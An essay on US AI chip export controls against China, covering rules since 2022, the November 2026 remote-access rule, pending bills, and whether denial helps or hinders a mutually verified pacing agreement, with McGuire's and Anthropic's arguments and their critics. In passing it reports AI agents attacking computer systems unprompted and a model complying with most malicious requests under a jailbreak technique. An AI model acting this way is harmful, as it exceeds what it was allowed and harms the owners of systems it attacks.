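# Denying China advanced AI chips and winning its consent to mutual verification

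## US chip restrictions on China and what mutual verification means

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, which companies use to train and run the most capable AI systems. The restrictions also cover the machines that make such chips and, since November 2026, much of the computing time that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Keeping a technology from a rival in this way is called denial. The United States does this through export controls, which are rules that forbid or require a license for the sale of listed goods and technology abroad.

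Researchers have meanwhile drafted international agreements to slow or cap frontier AI development. Neither Washington nor Beijing would trust the other to comply with such a pacing agreement without verification, so most of the drafts rely on counting chips and monitoring their use. The agreements would therefore cover the same chips as US export controls. An H200 in an Inner Mongolia data center needed a US license to get there, and treaty inspectors would register and monitor it just as they would an H200 in Virginia. American negotiators would be asking Beijing to open its data centers to inspection while their own government limits which chips China can put in them.

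### Why computing power matters, and who controls it

Companies train a frontier model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on many chips at once. The total, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the running time. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, ten thousand H200s would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and a hundred thousand would take about 29 days. So a government that limits how many chips a country has also limits how large a model its companies can train in a useful time, and how many experiments and users they can support while doing so. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can calculate the most computation that anyone could have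 used for training there.

Data and algorithms matter too, but they are easy to copy and hard to see. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) singles out computing hardware because it is a physical asset that states can control in ways others can check. The paper also assumes, as a precaution, that algorithms may improve quickly and get much more capability from the same hardware. If they do, any limit set in chips or FLOP, whether an export threshold or a treaty cap, will permit more capable AI over time unless someone lowers it.

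Few companies can make these chips. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the best-known ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes who controls the later steps. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins processor to memory. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms or states control it that they can cut others off.

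Most of the chokepoints are outside the United States, which has two ways to extend its controls to them. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software, including AI chips from TSMC's plants, which therefore fall under American licensing. For chipmaking machines, it has relied heavily on persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls. China has its own chip designers and foundries, led by Huawei and SMIC, but they make far fewer chips than their foreign competitors.

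Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which China owns 1.12 million, or about one in eighteen. Another 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or to owners that Epoch could not identify. The estimates also count chips by owner, not by who rents them. The compute gap, which is the ratio of the computing power available to American firms to that available to Chinese firms, is therefore less certain than it appears from these figures.

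### The rules since October 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. It released the first of the current series on October 7, 2022, covering advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023, preamble). The 2022 rules restricted chips that reached thresholds for both processing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with two models for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower links but nearly the same processing speed.

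In October 2023 BIS dropped the test on links and relied instead on total processing performance (TPP) and performance per unit of chip area. TPP is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The change brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. BIS also began to require licenses for sales to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they take delivery. It reminded exporters of this in guidance of May 31, 2026, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

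In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights (the learned numbers) of certain AI models. Its declared aim, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to large chip clusters to those who accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, although people often describe the announcement as a repeal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another client note, describes lasting confusion about which parts still applied.

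The other reversal concerned the H20, a chip that Nvidia built to stay under the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for it, which stopped sales. In July the government promised to grant the licenses, and in August President Trump confirmed a deal under which Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip.

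In December 2025 Trump said that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The licensing terms came in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from January 15. Until then BIS had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial. It now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X and exclude Nvidia's newer B200. The exporter has to certify several things:

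- Sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert foundry capacity from them.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test samples from each shipment there before export.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorized remote use.

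The exporter must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The easing applied only to shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for a site in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

How much trade followed is unclear. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. If that single report is right, an opening that looked large in January had closed in practice by the end of the year.

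### The November 2026 rule

Remote access, which means using chips over the internet in another country's data center without owning or importing them, remained the widest gap in the restrictions. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent one abroad.

An interim final rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close the gap. In an unusual arrangement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

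Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster's lawyers give the threshold as a combined 12,000,000 TPP. An H200 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work among several buildings, because BIS adds up data centers that are networked to act as one. A license is also required if an operator starts serving Chinese customers only after the chips have arrived. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

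Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. A data center with 760 chips is far below that threshold. American officials will therefore detect few breaches by satellite, and will depend on what operators know about their customers and choose to report.

BIS also imposed license requirements on chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, which means moving goods to a forbidden user or country after a legal sale. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the transaction. The concern about diversion has some basis. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into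 China. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, writes that Commerce has restricted seven Asian firms while federal investigators look into rerouted chips.

BIS has also changed its rules for foundries. It presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip, which makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have AI chips made abroad under a harmless description. An April notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed three ways to overcome the presumption: BIS has approved the designer, BIS has approved the packaging company, or the designer meets criteria that make it "authorized." The November rule narrows the options for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its parent has its headquarters. It also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027,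 so the details may still change.

### Bills before Congress

Every step so far has been an executive act, which a president can reverse without anyone's approval. The H200 rule did not go through a comment period. Congress may soon put limits into law. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) lists three bills that senators were considering for the annual defense authorization act, and their prospects improved in November after news of a relationship between Huang and a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted the House speaker on a growing consensus for limits. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).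 Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the package needed before release. None of the bills was law as of December 4.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. During those 18 months, a president would need Congress's agreement to offer Blackwell-class chips in a negotiation. Trump might dislike that, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the president will have to sign almost anything in the defense bill.

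The MATCH Act would give Washington 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable controls on selling and servicing chipmaking machines. Commerce would then have to extend American controls to the machines of any ally that had not. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), a Chinese state media report, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies and is lobbying to remove the bill from the defense package. Faisal reports that negotiators have already softened one part of the bill. An earlier text would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but they would now need American permission instead. Beijing denounced all three bills in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

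The Chip Security Act, which comes closest to the subject of verification, would have Commerce require a mechanism for detecting whether exported chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible mechanisms: facility inspections, company attestations, and signals that a chip sends in response to a ping. Pinging is a form of location verification, a technical check that a chip is in the country or facility its owner declares. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a House committee's March 2026 version of the bill, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site and gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking mandates potentially infeasible,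 but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips.

### What mutual verification would ask of each side

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process that lets the parties to an agreement assess each other's compliance. They call the state that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. Under mutual verification, or reciprocal monitoring, the United States and China would each have to be both Prover and Verifier.

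Verification would begin with each government declaring its AI chips and the sites that hold them when it joins, and the parties would keep a registry. In the model that Koopmanschap and Barten adopt from an earlier draft agreement, both sides would also move their chips into monitored facilities. New chips would enter the registry at the factory, and inspectors would follow them through testing and packaging to installation. Both this tracking and the denial of chips are feasible because only a handful of plants make the parts.

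Each side would then have to give the other access to its data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten collect measures from eight proposals, including resident inspectors, short-notice inspections, tamper-proof cameras, meters on a site's power supply and network, and reporting functions built into the chips. Harack and colleagues rely more on devices than on inspectors. They propose narrow-purpose verification hardware inside each data center, plus a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust. Computers there would examine sensitive records and release only the verdict.

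This access is meant to show that large training runs stay within the agreed limit. One method is to rerun part of a declared run. The developer logs the training data, the code and periodic snapshots of the model. The Verifier picks a stretch of training between two snapshots, repeats it on trusted hardware, and compares the result with the later snapshot. If the two match, and the declared work accounts for what the site's chips could have done in that time, the chips had little capacity left for an undeclared run. If the Verifier still cannot tell what a machine is doing, the operator would switch it off and the Verifier would confirm that it stays off.

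Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Epoch AI, working from permits, company documents and satellite images, had located facilities with only 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could surely do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other parts of a verification system, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more of them to check. How soon that happens depends on how fast the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

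The rest is not ready either. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-center computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Much of the difficulty is political. Inspection that reveals enough to detect cheating may also reveal secrets that the inspector can exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. A Chinese monitoring device in an American data center might sit a few racks away from the weights of an unreleased model or from work for the Pentagon, and an American device in China would raise the same fear there. Koopmanschap and Barten reach more confident conclusions, but they assess only technical feasibility, which is just part of what an agreement would need.

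### How this differs from checks on a buyer

The United States already asks for some of these things from companies that buy its chips. The H200 rule requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers and describe their physical security. The Chip Security Act could put auditors in their buildings. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track processors for American government audits. These are end-use checks, conditions that an exporter or its government attaches to a sale to make sure the goods stay with the approved user and are used for the approved purpose.

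Through end-use checks, American officials learn where exported chips are and who uses them, but Chinese officials learn nothing about American data centers. A location signal from an H200 shows where that chip is, but not what anyone trains on it or whether there are Huawei chips nearby, which an agreement to cap training would have to count. A buyer who fails a check loses access to further chips, on terms that the US government wrote and can change. Under a mutual agreement, each party could respond to the other's violation by suspending its own compliance.

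Export enforcement and mutual verification may use the same equipment. If the Commerce Department can verify a chip's location, a joint registry could in principle do so too, though engineers would have to settle who holds the cryptographic keys and who sees the results. A Chinese firm's acceptance of location signals as a condition of buying H200s is not evidence that Beijing would accept inspectors in its own laboratories.

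Chip restrictions could continue after states agree to verify each other. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include export controls on AI chips, and in the system they describe, members would by default deny any transfer of chips outside it. If China joined, that default would no longer apply to transfers from other members to China.

### Four positions

Analysts and officials who take both policies seriously fall into roughly four groups. Some want to tighten the controls before negotiating, because they think Beijing will accept monitoring only when it is clearly behind and cannot expect to catch up. Others think the controls make agreement harder, because they give Beijing reason to build a chip industry beyond Washington's reach and to see any inspection scheme as another way to hold China back. A third group would offer chips or relief from the controls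 in return for monitoring, often with a snapback that automatically restores the restrictions if China breaks the deal. The fourth group would keep the controls in place and negotiate verification separately, as a matter of shared safety.

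## The case for tightening controls before negotiating

Analysts who would tighten the controls first still want an agreement with China. They think any agreement worth having depends on a wide American lead in AI, because Beijing will accept limits only once it has stopped expecting to catch up. McGuire makes this case most fully in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay from May 2026, when President Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing. McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia before he led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, and he treats a deal on AI as an arms control problem.

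### Why McGuire expects no serious deal today

McGuire accepts that the United States and China share an interest in stopping terrorists from using an AI model to make a biological weapon, which could kill people in both countries. He thinks preventing this will eventually take cooperation, but he doubts the danger matters much to Beijing now. He says Chinese leaders care more about falling further behind the United States, which he put eight months ahead, and that they believe they can close that gap.

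McGuire therefore expects Beijing to use safety talks to get technology. He writes that at the only such meeting under Biden, in 2024, Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls while American experts talked about shared risks. A cap on frontier AI would also make it harder for China to catch up, so he thinks Beijing would almost certainly refuse one and would probably cheat if it signed.

McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI as arms control, which he says it deeply distrusts. He reports that leading People's Liberation Army strategists call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China has a poor record of keeping its arms-control commitments, though he does not list the cases. He also thinks China's leaders have not had an experience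 like the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which changed their American and Soviet counterparts. In his telling, nuclear negotiators achieved nothing of substance until that crisis. The next summer the two governments agreed on a hotline for emergencies and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

The 1963 agreements are a modest precedent for AI, since neither agreement let the two countries send inspectors into each other's territory. The test ban left out underground explosions because Washington and Moscow could not agree on the on-site inspections needed to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. A cap on AI training would require the kind of access that both governments refused even though they had just come close to nuclear war.

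McGuire is no more encouraged by the 2024 agreement between the United States and China that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. He calls the agreement sensible, but it did not slow anyone's AI development. He suspects that nuclear launch is the only military function in which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

### How pressure would lead to an agreement

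McGuire sees three ways for Washington to change Beijing's calculation. It could loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that Beijing would keep an agreement and not turn its stronger AI against the United States. It could keep the present policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating. Or it could mount a "maximum pressure" campaign, closing every gap in the controls to widen the American lead. He rejects the first two options as gambles, since loosening depends on China's goodwill and waiting depends on a disaster.

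American officials could continue talks during the campaign, but only about safety, and would refuse to discuss export controls. McGuire advised Trump to use the Beijing summit to create the conditions for a later agreement rather than to seek one there. He also compares chip sales to helping a rival with its nuclear weapons program, which the United States and the Soviet Union never did for each other.

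The controls had four gaps when he wrote. Chinese companies could buy some American chips legally, rent others abroad, smuggle them through third countries, or use American technology to make their own. The November rule has since restricted renting. The three bills before Congress would deal with much of the rest. The AI Overwatch Act addresses legal sales, the Chip Security Act addresses smuggling, and the MATCH Act addresses chipmaking machines.

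McGuire estimates that the American lead could grow from eight months to 18 or 24 if Washington tightened the controls significantly. He argues that Chinese companies still depend on American chips, since China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms have. He also says that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, extending the lead from eight months to 24 would increase it from two doublings to six.

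He thinks a gap that large would persuade Beijing both to sign an agreement and to comply with it. Chinese leaders who saw American AI as a grave and growing threat would value even modest limits on it enough to negotiate for them. They would have little leverage, so the terms would favor Washington. They would then keep the agreement for fear that the United States, with its better models, would detect cheating and retaliate.

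Some of McGuire's own evidence counts against this. If Chinese strategists believe that strong powers use arms control to protect their advantages, an offer from a country two years ahead would confirm it. If they think Moscow weakened itself by making concessions, they have a reason not to concede when they are weak. The missile crisis is also an awkward model for a pressure campaign because it frightened both governments, while McGuire's campaign is meant to frighten only one. It is less clear why the other government would feel the "visceral sense of responsibility" that he credits to the negotiators of 1963.

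McGuire could answer that Beijing would only have to prefer a limited American program to an unlimited one, even if it still disliked arms control. That is plausible if Chinese leaders conclude that they cannot catch up. If they conclude only that catching up will take longer and cost more, his own premise implies that they will keep trying.

### From fewer chips to a longer lead

McGuire does not show how he gets from tighter controls to 18 or 24 months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, gives a similar range of 12 to 24 months and explains more of the reasoning. A laboratory with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments, so it finds better algorithms sooner. As AI models do more of the research, more chips also let the laboratory run more of them as researchers. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in computing power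 compounds.

Anthropic had already centered its case to Congress on chips. Testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Chhabra also faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly.

But Anthropic makes the 12-to-24-month lead conditional on stopping distillation as well as on tighter chip controls. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by doing this. It accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs. It thinks tighter chip controls could also materially hamper distillation, because a laboratory needs a minimum of computing power to do it well.

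Theft could shorten the lead still faster. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can copy the models or steal the secrets behind them overnight, and says that leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves from a state. To get a two-year lead, a government would have to secure American laboratories as well as restrict chips. McGuire mentions distillation but bases the estimate of 18 to 24 months on export controls, so it is better read as the lead that might result if the other leaks were closed too.

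### Using the lead to make AI safer

Anthropic's paper gives a second reason for wanting the lead. Its two scenarios for 2028 are one in which the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and one in which Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and that governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. A wide lead would relieve that pressure on the American side and give democracies time to set rules.

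The paper also argues that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese laboratories also often release their models' weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

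These figures support the claim that it matters who leads, but they do not show that a longer American lead would make Chinese laboratories more careful. A laboratory two years behind might cut more corners to catch up. Anthropic says that a lead would increase American influence over safety in China and that talks are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large, but it does not explain how that influence would work.

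In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, connected the lead to a call for American companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models reliably follow human intentions.

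In a passage quoted by Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei says that the slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. If the companies slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that the Americans were avoiding, and perhaps gain military dominance. He therefore also asks Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

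Amodei (2026) kept this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," and called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." He welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the White House had arranged with Beijing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also supports all three chip bills and argues that the United States has other ways to slow China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

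### How long a slowdown the lead allows

Amodei's rule lets us compare the length of the lead with the time safety work needs. His November essay proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the rule's effect with a forecasting model built at the AI Futures Project. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

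Delays of that size would fit within the eight-month lead that McGuire described. The United States could adopt the waiting period without first widening its lead, provided the lead has not shrunk much since May. Parrack put it at a few months in October, so the margin may be small.

The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would not fit within the present lead, but it would fit within a lead about as long as McGuire and Anthropic think tighter controls could produce. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which no export control is likely to provide, and concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, and he would then go as slowly as possible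 and try to slow China down. So tighter controls do most for safety if the necessary work takes longer than the present lead but no more than about two years, and nobody knows whether it will.

Even with a lead over China, American companies would still be racing each other. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." If a company's nearest competitor is also American, widening the gap with China does little to give it more time for testing. Amodei argues that companies and democratic governments should agree on common standards and limits at home, some of which would need government help to be legal. Without those limits, companies could use a two-year national lead to make models more capable.

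Amodei's argument is also hard to combine with McGuire's. Amodei wants to use the lead to gain time for safety, while McGuire wants to keep it so that Beijing will negotiate and comply. Each month that American companies slow down while Chinese companies do not shortens the lead by a month. If the United States used up a 24-month lead on safety, it would enter negotiations with little of the superiority that McGuire relies on.

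Parrack addresses this problem by separating the lead in models from the lead in chips. He estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra experiments bring diminishing returns, he thinks that 3.5 times the computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. That would still let American companies give up some of their lead in models and then match or exceed China's pace with a fraction of their chips. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China for everything else. On this argument, Washington can slow down as long as it keeps its advantage in chips, so it is reluctant to trade the controls away.

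### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would gain from much of what it recommends. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony." American critics raise the same conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slower race. Shultz considers distillation a commercial problem that Amodei presents as a national security threat.

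The 2028 paper gives these critics some support. Besides tighter chip controls, it recommends that the government punish distillation and promote American AI abroad, which would deny Chinese companies a foothold in foreign markets. It proposes no limits on American laboratories. Anthropic also buys a great deal of computing power, and it may find chips easier to get if fewer go to its Chinese competitors.

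In later essays, Amodei asks for rules that would bind Anthropic, including mandatory testing, outside evaluators working inside the company and government power to block dangerous training. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial." In Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks that estimate is somewhat too low, and that the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it.

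Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its claims, but the argument does not depend on the company's motives, since McGuire, who works for a think tank, supports nearly the same policy. A more useful criticism is that Anthropic is too confident. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma. The 2028 paper does consider only two futures: Washington tightens the controls and leads comfortably, or it does not and China draws level. It leaves out the possibility that the controls work, the lead grows, and Beijing still refuses to negotiate.

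### What would make a later agreement verifiable

McGuire says any agreement reached now would be "impossible to verify." Yet he expects Beijing to comply with a later agreement for fear that Washington would catch it cheating. The only difference he names between now and then is that American AI models would be further ahead.

Better models could help American intelligence agencies search satellite images, procurement records and intercepted messages for signs of hidden data centers, or break into Chinese networks. McGuire does not say which of these uses he has in mind or how reliable they would be. Small sites would still be hard to find, and analysts who found one might not be able to tell what its chips were computing without inspectors or monitoring devices.

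Imperfect detection might still be enough to deter cheating. A government that weighed the risks would comply if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the harm from reprisal, exceeded its expected gain from cheating. Superior AI could help the United States detect violations and make its reprisals more damaging. But maximum pressure would already have cut off the chips, so Washington would have to threaten something other than withholding them, such as sanctions, cyberattacks or an end to its own restraint. The last of these might worry Beijing most, but only if the United States had accepted limits that China valued.

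The lead would not produce the tools for verification either. Harack and colleagues allow five years for building them, well beyond the 24 months at the top of McGuire's range. Engineers could start now, and even the safety-only talks that McGuire favors could include joint tests of monitoring devices. Waiting would also make inspection harder, because the sites that inspectors must find will shrink as algorithms improve.

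McGuire's account of compliance also covers only China, so the agreement he describes is closer to American monitoring of China than to mutual verification. Beijing would have worse models and little leverage, so it could hardly rely on its own spying and threats to hold Washington to the agreement. It would need inspectors or trusted devices in American data centers, and McGuire does not discuss whether the United States would admit them.

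### Whether the leader would accept limits

McGuire says the agreement would place "modest constraints" on American AI and that China would have little leverage. If so, it is hard to see why Washington would accept limits for China's sake, particularly as he thinks a narrower gap with China would expose the United States to Chinese cyberattacks and cause its companies to lose markets.

Supporters reply that the United States needs limits for its own safety, whatever China does. McGuire thinks that dangerous models in the wrong hands threaten both countries, and Amodei wants laws to slow American development before any treaty exists. Supporters also argue that a country far ahead can accept limits that would seem too risky in a close race. Parrack's estimates support this, suggesting that American laboratories could hold back a good deal of research without letting China pass them.

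These are good reasons for Congress to regulate American laboratories, but weaker reasons for a treaty. Congress could repeal a limit it adopted for domestic reasons, and Chinese officials would have no right to check whether companies obeyed it. Beijing would get more from a binding, inspected limit, but Washington would have less need to offer one as the American position grew stronger.

The case for a lead also has no natural stopping point. Anthropic says that a larger American lead attracts allies, customers and talent, which enlarge the lead further, and that the competition has no finish line. Neither Anthropic nor McGuire says how large the lead should be before the United States stops widening it and starts bargaining over its own limits. Until someone does, Chinese officials have little reason to believe that the pressure would end in an agreement, and American officials could always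 decide to wait for a stronger position.

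## The case that chip controls make agreement harder

Critics of the controls doubt that a government under this kind of pressure would open its data centers to the country applying it. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, raised a version of this objection to Anthropic's 2028 paper in May 2026, soon after it appeared. In a Substack post quoted by the news site Domino Theory, he wrote that the paper does not explain why deeper work on safety would survive the diplomatic consequences of "sharper competitive denial." He added that publicly blaming Chinese progress on illicit extraction, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier."

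Triolo is a little unfair to the paper, since Anthropic lists talent first among the reasons that Chinese models are close to American ones. But he has found a real gap in its argument. Anthropic thinks talks are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large, and does not explain why Chinese officials would still want to cooperate after the campaign that enlarged it. Critics in both countries give several reasons to expect they would not, some better supported than others.

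### Why safety proposals look like containment

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, asks Americans to consider how the controls look from China. He told The Wire China that Chinese companies may not buy the chips or the machines that make them, or take advice on running chip clusters from people with American connections. He called this "an act of aggression" that cannot help the two governments talk. Mallaby used to support the controls, and argued for them in a long Washington Post essay in January 2023.

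Chinese officials who think Washington meant to hold their country back are reading the policy correctly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a podcast debate with Mallaby, McGuire said that he and his colleagues in the Biden administration expected powerful AI to improve everything from battlefield decisions to cyberattacks, and thought it extremely important to be as far ahead as possible. The first Trump administration had cut off Huawei, and the Biden administration extended that method to all of China.

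Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives much the same account in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). In Cai's view, the Biden administration targeted "the entire process by which China's frontier AI capability is generated." Its officials spoke of a "small yard, high fence," meaning strict protection for a few critical technologies, but Cai observes that the range of protected technologies kept growing.

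Both the chip controls and most plans for verification rest on the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling computing power. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, Triolo writes that the idea's early advocates worried about misuse by anyone, and that the focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. So Beijing first encountered limits on computing power as a measure against China. Triolo also quotes a 2024 essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to block or delay their adversaries' access to chips until those adversaries would rather "give up competing with democracies" and share in the benefits of AI. Anyone in Beijing who remembers that passage has a reason to be wary of Amodei's current safety proposals.

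Chinese commentators are wary of Anthropic. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accuses the company of advising Washington on how to contain China's AI sector, and cites its job advertisements for geopolitical analysts, which offer up to $295,000 a year. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a Fudan research center where Cai is deputy director, shares other critics' suspicion of Anthropic's commercial motives.

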